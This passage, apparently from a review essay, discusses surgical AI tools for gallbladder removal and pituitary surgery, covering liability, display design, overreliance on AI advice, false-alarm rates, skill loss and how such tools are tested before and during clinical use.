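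Rare events are the main argument for keeping a surgeon in charge. *Evolving surgical teams* points out that developers often train surgical models on only dozens of cases, too few to include many unusual ones. Surgeons may not have seen a particular rare event either, but they can reason about it from general knowledge and call someone. In the invented Mirizzi case, the laboratory telephoned with the decisive clue, and the surgeon then changed the goal of the operation. An autonomous system could also receive blood test results, but its designers would have to foresee which information might matter.

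This argument assumes that the surgeon is ready to take over. *Evolving surgical teams* expects surgeons to move towards supervision and high-level decisions. A surgeon supervising a robot that almost always succeeds would have little to do for long periods, and their attention can easily drift. Surgeons would also get less practice at operating, just as keyhole surgery has left them with less practice at open operations. Partial automation could therefore be less safe than either a surgeon or a reliable robot working alone, although nobody has tested this in surgery.

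For gallbladder removal, the present evidence favours tools that support the surgeon over tools that act on their own. Surgeons already cut the duct safely in more than 99% of operations, and the main remaining problem is deciding which tube to cut. The autonomous robot can do the cutting, but it has not yet been tested in cases where the right tube is hard to identify.

### Who is responsible when the tool is wrong

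Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the tool takes more of the decision. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues divide potential liability among three parties. A developer may be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn about known limits. A hospital may be liable if it uses a system it has not properly checked, or fails to update and monitor it. The surgeon still has to meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would do in the same circumstances.

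Surgeons could be at fault for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. A surgeon who clips the main duct because the software labelled it "cystic duct" may be negligent if a careful colleague would have noticed the mistake. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who relied on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. But there are few precedents for surgical AI, and companies may use their contracts with hospitals to shift liability away from themselves.

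Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025), in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, argue that surgeons using a tool during an operation need to know that it works as promised, but not how it reaches its recommendations. They expect tools with clear benefits to become part of the standard of care, which would make ignoring them riskier. Hashimoto and colleagues are more concerned about unexplained recommendations, partly because a surgeon cannot fully explain them to a patient who must consent. Surgeons routinely use drugs and devices whose workings they could not explain in detail, so evidence of benefit seems more important than an explanation. That evidence must cover the relevant kind of patient, since a tool with good average results may still perform poorly on a severely scarred gallbladder.

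When a tool only shows information or gives warnings, the surgeon clearly still decides. An autonomous robot would shift more responsibility to its manufacturer and the hospital, but a surgeon assigned to supervise it could still be blamed for failing to intervene in time. Before using such a robot, a hospital would need to specify when the surgeon must intervene and check that the surgeon would have enough time to do so.

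Even a tool that only gives warnings raises a legal question if it keeps a record. Some of the trauma clinicians feared that going against a recommendation could have legal consequences. A surgeon with the same fear might obey a warning they believe is false, and take an unnecessary X-ray or abandon a safe operation. But developers need records that link overridden warnings to patients' outcomes to find out which warnings were wrong. Hospitals should therefore decide who may see those records, and for what purpose, before surgeons start using the tool.

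## Designing the display and preventing overreliance

Anything a tool adds to the surgeon's screen competes with the tissue for attention. After choosing a tool's role, a design team therefore has to decide where and when the output appears and who sees it. The team also has to guard against overreliance, which means following the output when it is wrong or no longer checking it.

In *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues showed surgeons, nurses, trainees and biomedical engineers video demonstrations of GoNoGoNet, the program that colours safe and dangerous zones for dissection, and interviewed each person for about half an hour. Patients discussed the idea separately, in two groups. The preprint's abstract reports 22 interviews and 8 patients, but its results section reports 20 interviews (10 surgeons, 6 nurses,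 2 trainees and 2 engineers) and 6 patients.

One surgeon imagined being on autopilot in an easy case until a warning popped up: "It's like a slow-down moment." Moulton and colleagues described the same shift to effortful attention, but here software would trigger it. Another surgeon feared that the display would falsely reassure them that they were in the safe zone just before they injured a bile duct. A single display could have both effects, by interrupting surgeons with a red patch and reassuring them with a green one. The participants were describing what they expected after watching a demonstration, not their experience of using the tool in operations. Some may also have been more polite about GoNoGoNet because one of the researchers, Amin Madani, helped to develop it.

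### Main screen or second screen

An overlay, meaning computer-generated colours or outlines drawn on the live surgical video, puts information where the surgeon is about to act. The surgeon does not have to look away or match a tube on one screen to the same tube on another. A second screen leaves the surgical video untouched and may avoid compatibility problems between manufacturers, but participants in the SMART-OR interviews pointed out that someone has to bring it in, connect it and find room for it.

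Overlays can also cause inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews several experiments that show this with older, non-AI overlays. In one, ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. The researchers had left a screw inside and moved the optic nerve into the surgeon's path. With the ordinary picture, 12 of 17 participants noticed at least one of these. With outlines of hidden structures drawn on the picture, 1 of 15 did, although this group reached the target more accurately.

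In a follow-up study, all 50 participants had the same navigation information, either overlaid on the picture or on a second monitor. When asked directly about the screw, 8 of the 25 people with the overlay had seen it, compared with 15 of the 25 with the second monitor. Only one of the 50 had noticed the displaced nerve, so using a second monitor leaves much of the problem unsolved.

In another study, however, about a quarter of the surgeons and residents watching a video of an operation noticed a stray swab at the edge of the picture, whether or not the video had an overlay. Mental load made a larger difference. Only 3 of the 39 people who had to count instrument movements saw the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. The overlay itself may therefore do less harm than the extra work of using it, but these participants were not operating.

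None of these experiments tested what happens when the added information is wrong. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a setting far from surgery. The 32 participants, recruited from a university community, wore a headset and had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines in a two-floor building would give them coffee soonest, considering the walk and the queue. One display drew the machines and queues in their real positions, as if the walls were transparent, and the other was a small flat map. In half the trials, a simulated AI also suggested a machine. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were middling and one was the worst.

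The best choice earned 1 point, a middling one 0.5 and the worst 0. With the overlay, the median score was 0.66 without advice, 0.20 higher when the advice was right and 0.16 lower when it was wrong. With the map, neither right nor wrong advice changed the score significantly.

The overlay was also harder to use. Even without advice, people scored 0.66 with it and 0.88 with the map. Some said the figures in the queues hid one another, and that a machine just behind a wall looked close when the route to it was long. People may have followed the AI because they could not easily check its suggestion, rather than because it appeared within the scene. That explanation applies to surgery more readily than the overlay itself does, since a scarred hepatocystic triangle is also hard to check. The overlay's one advantage was that people afterwards pointed more accurately to their chosen machine's real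 position.

*Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes ten gallbladder removals in which surgeons watched the normal picture on the main monitor and software-marked landmarks on a second screen, with a delay of 0.09 seconds. The researchers considered the landmarks useful. This shows that a second screen is workable during real operations, but not that it leads to better decisions than an overlay.

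On this evidence, a team might use an overlay briefly to show where something is, and put text about the critical view of safety beside the picture. This advice is an inference, largely from studies that used model cadavers and coffee machines.

### Always on or on request

Surgeons who have tried GoNoGoNet want to control when it appears. *What is the educational value and clinical utility of artificial intelligence* (Hameed, Laplante and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 20 surgeons and trainees, 10 of whom had used GoNoGoNet during operations. All of them wanted to be able to turn it on and off, 30% said it disrupted the workflow and 20% reported a significant time lag. Only 40% thought it improved decisions during surgery, and half were neutral. Under a trial registration reposted by Syfrah, surgeons can switch between GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS, which assesses the critical view, or turn both off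 at any point.

A display that appears only on request keeps the surgeon's view uncluttered, but a surgeon who is sure they have the right duct when they don't will not ask for it. An always-on display can help that surgeon, but it adds something to look at throughout the operation, and people may stop noticing it.

The SMART-OR participants were similarly divided. Some surgeons would switch the overlay on now and then to check that they were still in the safe zone, and others would leave it on. Another option was a display that appears automatically only when the instruments approach a dangerous area.

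One small experiment in the inattentional blindness review compared these options. Medical students and junior doctors with no endoscopic experience looked for a bulging artery in a model head, where the researchers had left a surgical clip. Nine of the 10 people without guidance noticed the clip, compared with four of 10 with an overlay they could call up, four with a permanent wire-mesh overlay, four with guidance on a separate screen and two with a permanent solid overlay. With 10 people in each group, the differences between the kinds of guidance could easily be chance, but people who could call up the overlay still noticed the clip less often than those without guidance.

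A gallbladder tool could combine the two, showing an overlay on request during dissection and running one automatic check before the surgeon clips anything. The surgeon would control the display for most of the operation, and the check would run even if the surgeon had no doubts.

### Who sees the output

In a teaching hospital, a trainee often operates while a senior surgeon supervises. One surgeon in the SMART-OR study suggested showing the trainee the overlay and the senior surgeon the ordinary picture. The senior surgeon would then judge the anatomy independently of the overlay, which is valuable for the same reason as a second surgeon's fresh opinion.

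But this gives the overlay to the trainee, who is more likely to follow it. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of AI for eye disease, doctors recorded a preliminary decision before they saw the software's. When the two disagreed, trainees changed their decision 75% of the time and experts 43%. This suggests trying the reverse arrangement, in which the trainee names the structures from the plain picture and the supervisor compares the answer with the overlay. The higher rate doesn't show that trainees were gullible, because changing was often right.

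Showing the output to the whole room may also help assistants speak up. A trainee in the interviews said that if someone approached a marked red zone, it would become "an automatic discussion point". Assistants often hesitate to question a surgeon, and pointing to a red patch may be easier than saying "I think that's the wrong duct." But if the display shows no red patch, the assistant may feel less entitled to speak.

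### How to show confidence

This kind of software can attach a confidence level to each area it colours, and the surgeons disagreed about how to use these levels. One wanted the overlay shown only where confidence was at least 90%. Others wanted a yellow zone between green and red, as a prompt to slow down.

A high confidence threshold keeps the picture uncluttered, but it makes blank areas ambiguous. An uncoloured patch might be irrelevant tissue or tissue the software could not classify. If the gallbladder is badly inflamed, most of the overlay could disappear just when the surgeon most wants help. A yellow zone shows where the classification is uncertain, but in such a case it could cover the entire hepatocystic triangle, and the surgeon would learn only that the dissection is difficult.

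If the confidence figure is accurate, one in ten labels shown at 90% is wrong. Over 1,000 operations with one such label each, about 100 labels would be wrong, whereas surgeons injure a bile duct in about 3. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because surgeons catch many of their own misidentifications before cutting, but the gap is still a reason for a surgeon not to treat "cystic duct, 90%" as permission to cut.

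*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. Showing confidence as one of three colours avoids that false precision. Before choosing the confidence levels at which the colour changes, developers should check that areas the system labels with 90% confidence are labelled correctly nine times in ten, including when the tissue is inflamed.

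### When to stay silent

Most operations involve no dangerous misidentification, so most alarms will be false even if the software is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3 of 1,000 operations involve a dangerous misidentification and that the software makes one check in each operation. It detects 90% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and gives no alarm in 95% of the others (its specificity).

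| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misidentification | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| No dangerous misidentification | 49.85 | 947.15 | 997 |

That gives about 3 true alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly 95% of alarms are false. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would get about five false alarms a year and a true one about every four years. With so many false alarms, the surgeon would learn to dismiss them. The specificity would have to be about 99.7% for half of the alarms to be true.

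Each alarm also takes time to dismiss. The nearest measurement comes from a breast screening study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, in which ten readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds over cases with none. Some of this difference may be because the cases with many prompts were harder to read. Interruptions may do more harm in surgery, because a surgeon who looks away from a bleeding artery may lose sight of it.

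The number of checks matters as much as the accuracy of each one. If every check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the share of safe operations with at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of checks:

| Checks per operation | Safe operations with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

Software that judges every frame makes thousands of checks. Neighbouring frames look alike, so its errors would cluster and the total would be lower than the formula gives. Even so, the surgeon could still hear an alarm in most operations.

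A team can avoid much of this by limiting alarms to one or two planned moments. The best candidate is the pause that SAGES recommends before clipping or cutting, because the surgeon has already stopped and a false alarm requires only another look. However, the software then gives no earlier warning, which might be too late if the surgeon has already damaged a duct with heat or clips while controlling bleeding.

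Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on its wording. An alarm could mean "the critical view is incomplete" instead of "this is the wrong duct". The view was incomplete in 85% of operations in the Sichuan videos, so software with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about 765 correct alarms and 8 incorrect ones in 1,000 such operations. Surgeons could still learn to ignore these alarms as they would false ones, because nearly every operation with an alarm would end without an injury. A hospital where surgeons rarely obtain the view should teach them how to obtain it before installing an alarm.

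People seem more willing to accept AI's advice to stop than its advice to proceed. In *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, a survey of ophthalmologists and medical students, 77–79% said they would follow AI that advised against an operation. When AI recommended surgery and the clinician did not, 91% sided with the clinician. The cases were hypothetical, but the responses suggest that surgeons would tolerate a tool that only advises caution.

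### What wrong advice does to experts

A tool that only gives warnings can still mislead when it fails to give one. The ten mammography readers read the cases without AI, then with it six weeks later. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those images slightly less intently, though the differences in eye movement were tiny. False prompts did less harm, since readers correctly dismissed the wrongly flagged cases more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%).

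The drop shows that readers treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. It does not measure how many cancers they miss in ordinary screening, because the researchers had filled the test with AI errors. A surgical display should therefore distinguish "checked, nothing found" from "could not check", for instance when blood covers the lens. Even with that distinction, "nothing found" may reassure a surgeon too much.

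Explicit wrong advice can have a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell:

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
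|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

Time pressure might be expected to make overreliance worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI at least two weeks later. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Their estimates were more accurate on average with AI. But in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), an estimate that had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. Correct advice moved estimates from the wrong side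 to the right one 29 times.

These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19, but the researchers did not test this difference because there were so few cases. People did move significantly closer to the AI's estimate when they were short of time. The 7% may overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without AI and some people would probably have crossed the threshold anyway when they estimated the same image a second time.

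Like radiologists, surgeons interpret ambiguous images, sometimes quickly, and come to trust a tool that has been right many times. Unlike radiologists, they can move the tissue and see whether the advice still makes sense. But a surgeon usually has a belief about the anatomy before the tool displays a label. If the software mislabels the main bile duct as the cystic duct, the label will usually match what the surgeon already believes, giving them no reason to look again.

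### Experiments with surgeons

Surgeons sometimes change their reading of anatomy when software disagrees. In *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, beginners and experts marked landmarks on images of gallbladder removals, then watched a 20-second video with the software's display. They changed 43 of 160 markings, or 27%.

In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) measured whether the changes people made after seeing AI output were improvements. Six neurosurgical experts, 12 trainees and six medical students outlined the sella, the bony area through which surgeons reach the pituitary gland, on six images. They then saw the software's outline and could redraw their own. The researchers scored how well the participants' outlines overlapped with an agreed reference outline,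 where 100% is a perfect match.

Average overlap rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. Students gained most, from 66.2% to 78.9%, while experts went from 73.4% to 74.5%. But the software also made some outlines worse, on 22% of images for students and 17% for experts. Experts' outlines improved on only 36% of images, so about one got worse for every two that got better.

A worse outline may differ by only a few pixels, and would not necessarily cause a surgeon to cut into an artery. Khan and colleagues also chose clear images and used the software's real output, without adding serious errors. The experiment therefore shows that software can mislead surgical experts even if it helps them on average, but it does not show how they would respond to a confident label on the wrong duct.

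Fluent text can mislead surgeons too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% the other way. They had apparently accepted some of the models' reasoning at first because it was plausible. A surgeon who gets a plausible explanation from a vision–language model during an operation will have no expert answer to compare it with.

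### Deciding first and other remedies

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a call for radiologists to read each image unaided and record their impression first. When using the map, 22 of Liu and colleagues' 32 participants preferred a similar approach, picking a machine themselves and then checking the AI's suggestion. The map was also the display with which wrong advice did no significant harm.

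But wrong advice can still mislead people who decide before seeing it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and answered again. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points.

Deciding first may also make people too stubborn. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists who had committed to a diagnosis. They kept a correct diagnosis 86% of the time when the advice was wrong, but switched from a wrong diagnosis only 10% of the time when the advice was right. Neither this result nor the X-ray one shows what the same people would have done if they had seen the advice immediately, so how much deciding first helps remains uncertain.

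In gallbladder removal, the surgeon could decide first during the pause before clipping, naming the two structures aloud and saying which criteria of the critical view are met before the display appears. If the surgeon and the software disagreed, the team could take an X-ray or call a colleague without having to decide who was right. This is consistent with the eye study, in which doctors became less confident when the software disagreed with them. Nobody would need to admit a mistake to order another test, which might help with the stubbornness.

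Explaining the AI's suggestions is a less promising remedy. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations increased overreliance, perhaps because people took them as a sign that the AI was competent and didn't examine what they said. A reason the surgeon can check at a glance, such as "lower gallbladder still attached", may work better than a paragraph of reasoning, but this is a guess.

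*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists showing uncertainty among the possible remedies, along with training users to know when the software is unreliable. The review recommends these measures without testing them. A yellow zone is one way to show uncertainty, and it would be easy to test against a plain green and red display.

Software can also abstain, meaning it gives no answer when its confidence is low. This helps only if errors are more common when confidence is low. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 views and abstains on the 200 views it is least sure of. If 60 of the errors are among those 200, the error rate in the rest falls from 10% to 5%. If the errors are spread evenly, 80 remain in the other 800 views and the rate is still 10%. Abstaining does not help with a misleading view that looks normal, because nothing in the view lowers the software's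 confidence or gives the surgeon a reason to doubt it. When the software abstains, it should display a message such as "cannot judge this view", since a blank screen looks the same as approval.

### Help that offers no opinion

A tool can also make the surgeon's work easier without interpreting the anatomy. In keyhole surgery, an assistant holds the camera and has to guess where the surgeon wants to look. When the guess is wrong, the surgeon has to stop dissecting to correct the view.

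*Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts where the instruments will act next, then crops and enlarges the picture around that point. The software learned from recordings of where surgeons had worked, so experts did not have to label each frame. In 13 gallbladder removals, its predictions were closer to where the surgeon was looking than the camera assistant's gaze was.

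The researchers then compared 12 pairs of gallbladder removals by five surgeons, with the automatic framing used in one operation of each pair. With the framing, surgeons gave the assistant about three fewer instructions while clearing the hepatocystic triangle and about two fewer while separating the gallbladder from the liver. They also reported less workload, and measurements of brain activity and pupil size were consistent with this.

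The pairs were not randomised and the surgeons knew which view they had, so their expectations may account for some of the benefit. All of the camera assistants were novices, and the benefit might be smaller with an experienced one. The framing also required some attention, because it appeared on a second monitor beside the original picture and surgeons had to choose which to watch.

The software does not label the anatomy, so it cannot mislabel it. But it predicts where the surgeon is about to act, whether or not that is the right place. If the surgeon is heading for the main bile duct, the software will presumably centre it on the screen. Cropping also removes the edges of the picture, where the swab in the earlier experiment lay. The freed attention could help a surgeon notice that something is wrong, but Gu and colleagues measured workload, not whether surgeons noticed more.

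### Loss of skill

Overreliance can also develop over years, if surgeons stop practising a judgement that software makes for them. In *German surgeons’ perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, respondents agreed most with the concern about losing clinical judgement, although they were choosing from a list the researchers had written. The paper cites a study of abdominal CT scans in support. Between 2005 and 2019, doctors' suspected diagnosis when they requested a scan matched the final diagnosis less and less often, while the number of examinations rose. Doctors may have lost skill because scans were so easy to get, or they may have begun to order them earlier and for vaguer symptoms.

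Trainees are probably at greater risk of overreliance than their teachers. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, and they had presumably gained most of that experience without it. A surgeon who learns to find the cystic duct by looking for the green area may complete many operations without building up the knowledge their teachers have. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is gone.

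Skill loss could eventually make the software worse too. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) points out that AI learns from human data, so it will get worse if the people who supply the data become less skilled. If the next generation of experts learned the safe zones from GoNoGoNet, which itself learned them from experts, they would struggle to correct its mistakes.

Hospitals could have surgeons do some operations with the tool switched off, to maintain their unaided skills and check whether those skills have declined. But if the tool prevents injuries, the patients in those operations would go without its protection. Practising on recorded video without the tool avoids this problem, but surgeons can't feel the tissue.

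## Testing whether the tool improves decisions

Much of the design advice so far comes from other fields or is inferred from the decision models, so a team has to test it on its own tool. Developers usually start with tests that cannot harm a patient:

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded video | Whether the output matches experts' labels | Whether surgeons would decide better with it |
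| Simulation | Whether people decide or perform differently with the tool | Whether they would do so when responsible for a patient |
| Silent running in the operating room | Whether the software copes with live video, and how often it would raise an alarm | How surgeons would respond, because they do not see the output |
| First use with patients | Practical problems and obvious harm | Benefit, or uncommon harm |
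| Randomised trial | Whether the tool changed the outcome the trial measured | Its effect on rare injuries, unless the trial is enormous |
| Monitoring after adoption | Rare failures and changes in how people use the tool | What caused them, if there is nothing to compare with |

Most tools for gallbladder surgery are still near the top of this table. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review first posted in August 2026, sorted 39 reports by how far the tools had progressed. In 24, developers had gone no further than early trials or tests on their own data. Eight reports covered tests on later operations or at other hospitals, six covered use in the operating room, and one followed a tool after hospitals had adopted it. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. A handful of research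 groups produced many of the reports, so they represent fewer than 39 independent efforts.

### Accuracy on recorded video

Testing on recorded video is cheap and safe, and it can rule out a tool that plainly does not work, but it is easy to do badly. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so if developers randomly assign individual frames, instead of whole operations, to the training and test sets, they test the software on images very similar to those it was trained on. The hepatocystic anatomy review describes a model that scored 0.96 out of 1 for overlap with experts' outlines after such a split. On images from outside that dataset, the model missed substantial parts of the anatomy.

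Counting frames as separate cases also makes results look more certain than they are. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a test of software that recognises surgical actions. The test used 3,946 frames from 45 videos. Allowing for the similarity between frames from the same operation made the confidence interval for the main score 13 times wider. Of 46 surgical AI papers from a leading 2023 conference, only one reported confidence intervals, and the researchers found no general improvement in papers from the 2025 conference.

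Averages can hide the failures that matter most. Software that was wrong only for the two minutes before clipping in an hour-long operation would still be 97% accurate. In another of Reinke and colleagues' analyses, programs that outlined instruments looked reliable overall, but their typical overlap score fell by 0.34 when the instruments crossed.

The choice of patients also affects what a test can show. The hepatocystic anatomy review describes 40 planned operations in which software confirmed the critical view of safety every time, and three surgeons who did not know its results agreed. A program that always answered "complete" would have done equally well. In another 40 operations, software matched the surgeon's report in 33 of the 34 cases where the surgeon reported the view and in all six where the surgeon did not. With only six such cases, the 95% confidence interval for recognising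 an incomplete view runs from 54% to 100%. The software was also judged against the surgeon's own report, so a view that both wrongly accepted would have counted as a success. *The digital scalpel* (2026) points out that almost all of this evidence comes from planned operations on largely uninflamed gallbladders, where a good surgeon least needs help.

The number of injuries a tool prevents depends on how surgeons respond to its warnings as well as on its accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose software detects 90% of the cases in which a surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct. If surgeons notice 80% of its warnings in time and change their minds after half of those, the tool prevents 36% of the injuries (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), before subtracting any that it causes. Most published studies measure only the detection rate.

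Reinke and colleagues cite a similar gap with software that finds polyps during bowel examinations. The software had improved detection in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in community clinics it did not help doctors find more adenomas, the growths that can become cancer. It also added irrelevant findings and made the examinations longer. In the pituitary experiment by Khan and colleagues described earlier, people who saw the software's outline reached an average overlap of 77.5%. According to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*, the software alone scored 79.1%, though on a different set of images.

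### Decisions in simulation

Simulations can test how surgeons make decisions with the tool. Sonoda and colleagues tested their navigation system, which marks the gallbladder's surface and an "alert zone" near the main duct, on ten surgical trainees in Tokyo. The trainees were in their fifth or sixth year after qualifying, and most had removed dozens of gallbladders. They watched ten-second clips that stopped just before the first cut into the tissue over the gallbladder, then answered a question about where it was safe to cut. Each trainee saw five operations without the display and five others with it. Correct answers rose from 29 out of 50 (58%) without the display to 45 out of 50 (90%) with it. In a second task, recognising the edge of the gallbladder's surface, correct answers rose from 70% to 92%.

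This is a large improvement, and it concerns a real decision that comes early enough to prevent harm. But all the trainees saw the plain clips first and the enhanced ones second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The display also came close to giving the answer. Whether a cut counted as safe depended on its position relative to a line between landmarks, and the edge of the alert zone follows that line. The experiment therefore shows that trainees could read the display and were willing to trust it, but not what they would have done if the line had been in the wrong place.

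The researchers excluded operations on moderately or severely inflamed gallbladders, where the landmarks are hardest to find. The paper's discussion also gives different figures from its results section. It reports 64% instead of 58% for the first task without the display, and a rise from 62% to 88% for the second task. The improvement is large with either set of figures, but a team planning a bigger trial would need to know which is right.

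The colour of the alert zone deserves its own test. The system shows the zone in green, but GoNoGoNet uses green for tissue that is safe to dissect. A surgeon who moved between hospitals with different tools could take a warning to mean that dissection is safe.

A London group tested its pituitary surgery software in a more realistic simulation. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons removed a tumour from a physical model twice, once with the software and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They controlled the software's overlay with a pedal. With the software, their average score on a standard rating of technical skill rose from 17.3 to 19.8, but their workload also rose, from 22.3 to 26.4 on a questionnaire designed for surgeons. A tool that improves technique in a quiet simulation may help less in a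 real operation if it takes up attention the surgeon needs for bleeding or the rest of the team.

The published averages suggest that the experts improved almost as much as the trainees, although the researchers conclude that trainees benefited while experts' performance stayed high and stable. If all 19 surgeons count equally, the four experts' average must have risen from about 20.0 to 22.0, compared with the trainees' gain of 2.6 points. Four people are too few to show whether or not experts benefit.

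The London experiment measured technique, and the Tokyo one tested decisions only in cases without serious trouble. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, 2026) used a design better suited to studying missed errors. It randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch videos with or without AI colouring. Three of the five videos contained real injuries, some of which the operating team had not noticed, and the other two showed similar operations without an injury. Without those two, a display that made surgeons suspect an injury everywhere would have looked like a success. A gallbladder team could use the same design with recordings of bile duct injuries, stopping each video before the cut so that the surgeon still has a decision to make.

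### Silent running

In silent running, software analyses a live operation but the surgeon does not see its output. The early Strasbourg trial described at the start worked this way, using software called SurgFlow that ran several neural networks during the operation. BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room*, the researchers' own account, explains that most operating rooms lack both the connections and the computing power for this. Running all the networks at once on a computer built for operating rooms was therefore an advance.

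The researchers add that the staff, and an audience watching one operation by live stream, agreed that such predictions could improve safety and efficiency. This is an opinion about a demonstration, and the trial covered only three operations. A system that failed in one operation in three would still have about a 30% chance of completing three without a failure.

A longer silent run could answer some of the questions about alarms without risk to patients. Across 200 consecutive operations, including emergencies, a team could record how often the software would have raised an alarm, how often it could not judge the view, and whether its alarms came before or after the surgeon slowed down. If most came after, the alarms would mostly give surgeons information they already had. The team should choose the software version and alarm threshold before starting and keep them unchanged, because tuning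 them on the same operations would make the tool look better than it is.

### First use with patients

In the ten gallbladder removals described earlier, surgeons had landmarks on a second screen. The hepatocystic anatomy review also reports a series of 20 with similar landmarks. The London group began using its pituitary software in operations on patients in 2026. *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, posted that June, reports that six patients enrolled and the system ran in four of their operations. The team could not use it in the other two because of a fault that made the computer restart, which they discovered before surgery began.

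The display was on a second monitor, as a teaching aid, so the surgeon's main picture was unchanged. According to the trial plan in a registry entry reposted by Syfrah (2026), tablets would face the trainees and nurses instead of the lead surgeon. The team could then follow the anatomy and anticipate the next step without asking the surgeon to stop and explain. Between operations, the researchers updated the hardware, enlarged the training data and added other structures, including the carotid arteries, which a surgeon must not injure.

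The study found no harm from the software and no significant distraction of the surgeon, but with only four operations this is only mildly reassuring. If the display distracted surgeons in one operation in five, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no distraction in four operations. Finding the restart fault was more useful, because it made a third of the planned uses fail and no accuracy score would have revealed it. The group could fix it before anyone depended on the display. The next stage will cover about 20 to 30 patients.

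On 27 August 2026, newspapers called an operation at the same hospital a world first. The patient, Rhys Hibbert, had an 11 mm pituitary tumour that threatened his sight, and surgeons removed it successfully in May. University College London said in its announcement, reposted by Human Progress, that AI helped the team "make more precise decisions" by highlighting critical structures.

Hibbert's operation was almost certainly part of the study of six patients, although neither the study's summary nor the press reports say so. The hospital, type of surgery and researchers are the same, and the university calls Hibbert the first patient to have surgery in this way. The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI aided brain tumour operation* (2026) names the same make of computer as the trial's registry entry. The entry gives an expected start date of 1 June, after Hibbert's operation, but that was an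 estimate made in the spring.

If so, the announcement claims more than the study can support. The researchers set up the display for teaching and did not test whether any decision changed. The Next Web notes that nobody has released accuracy or outcome figures for the operation. The patient charity brainstrust points out that one good result cannot show that the AI caused it. Surgeons removed such tumours successfully before they had this software.

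### The Toronto randomised trial

Only a comparison between similar operations with and without the tool can show whether it made a difference. The hepatocystic anatomy review found no study up to 15 August 2026 that had randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to live AI assistance and measured clinical outcomes. A trial in Toronto (NCT07186803) is the closest to such a study.

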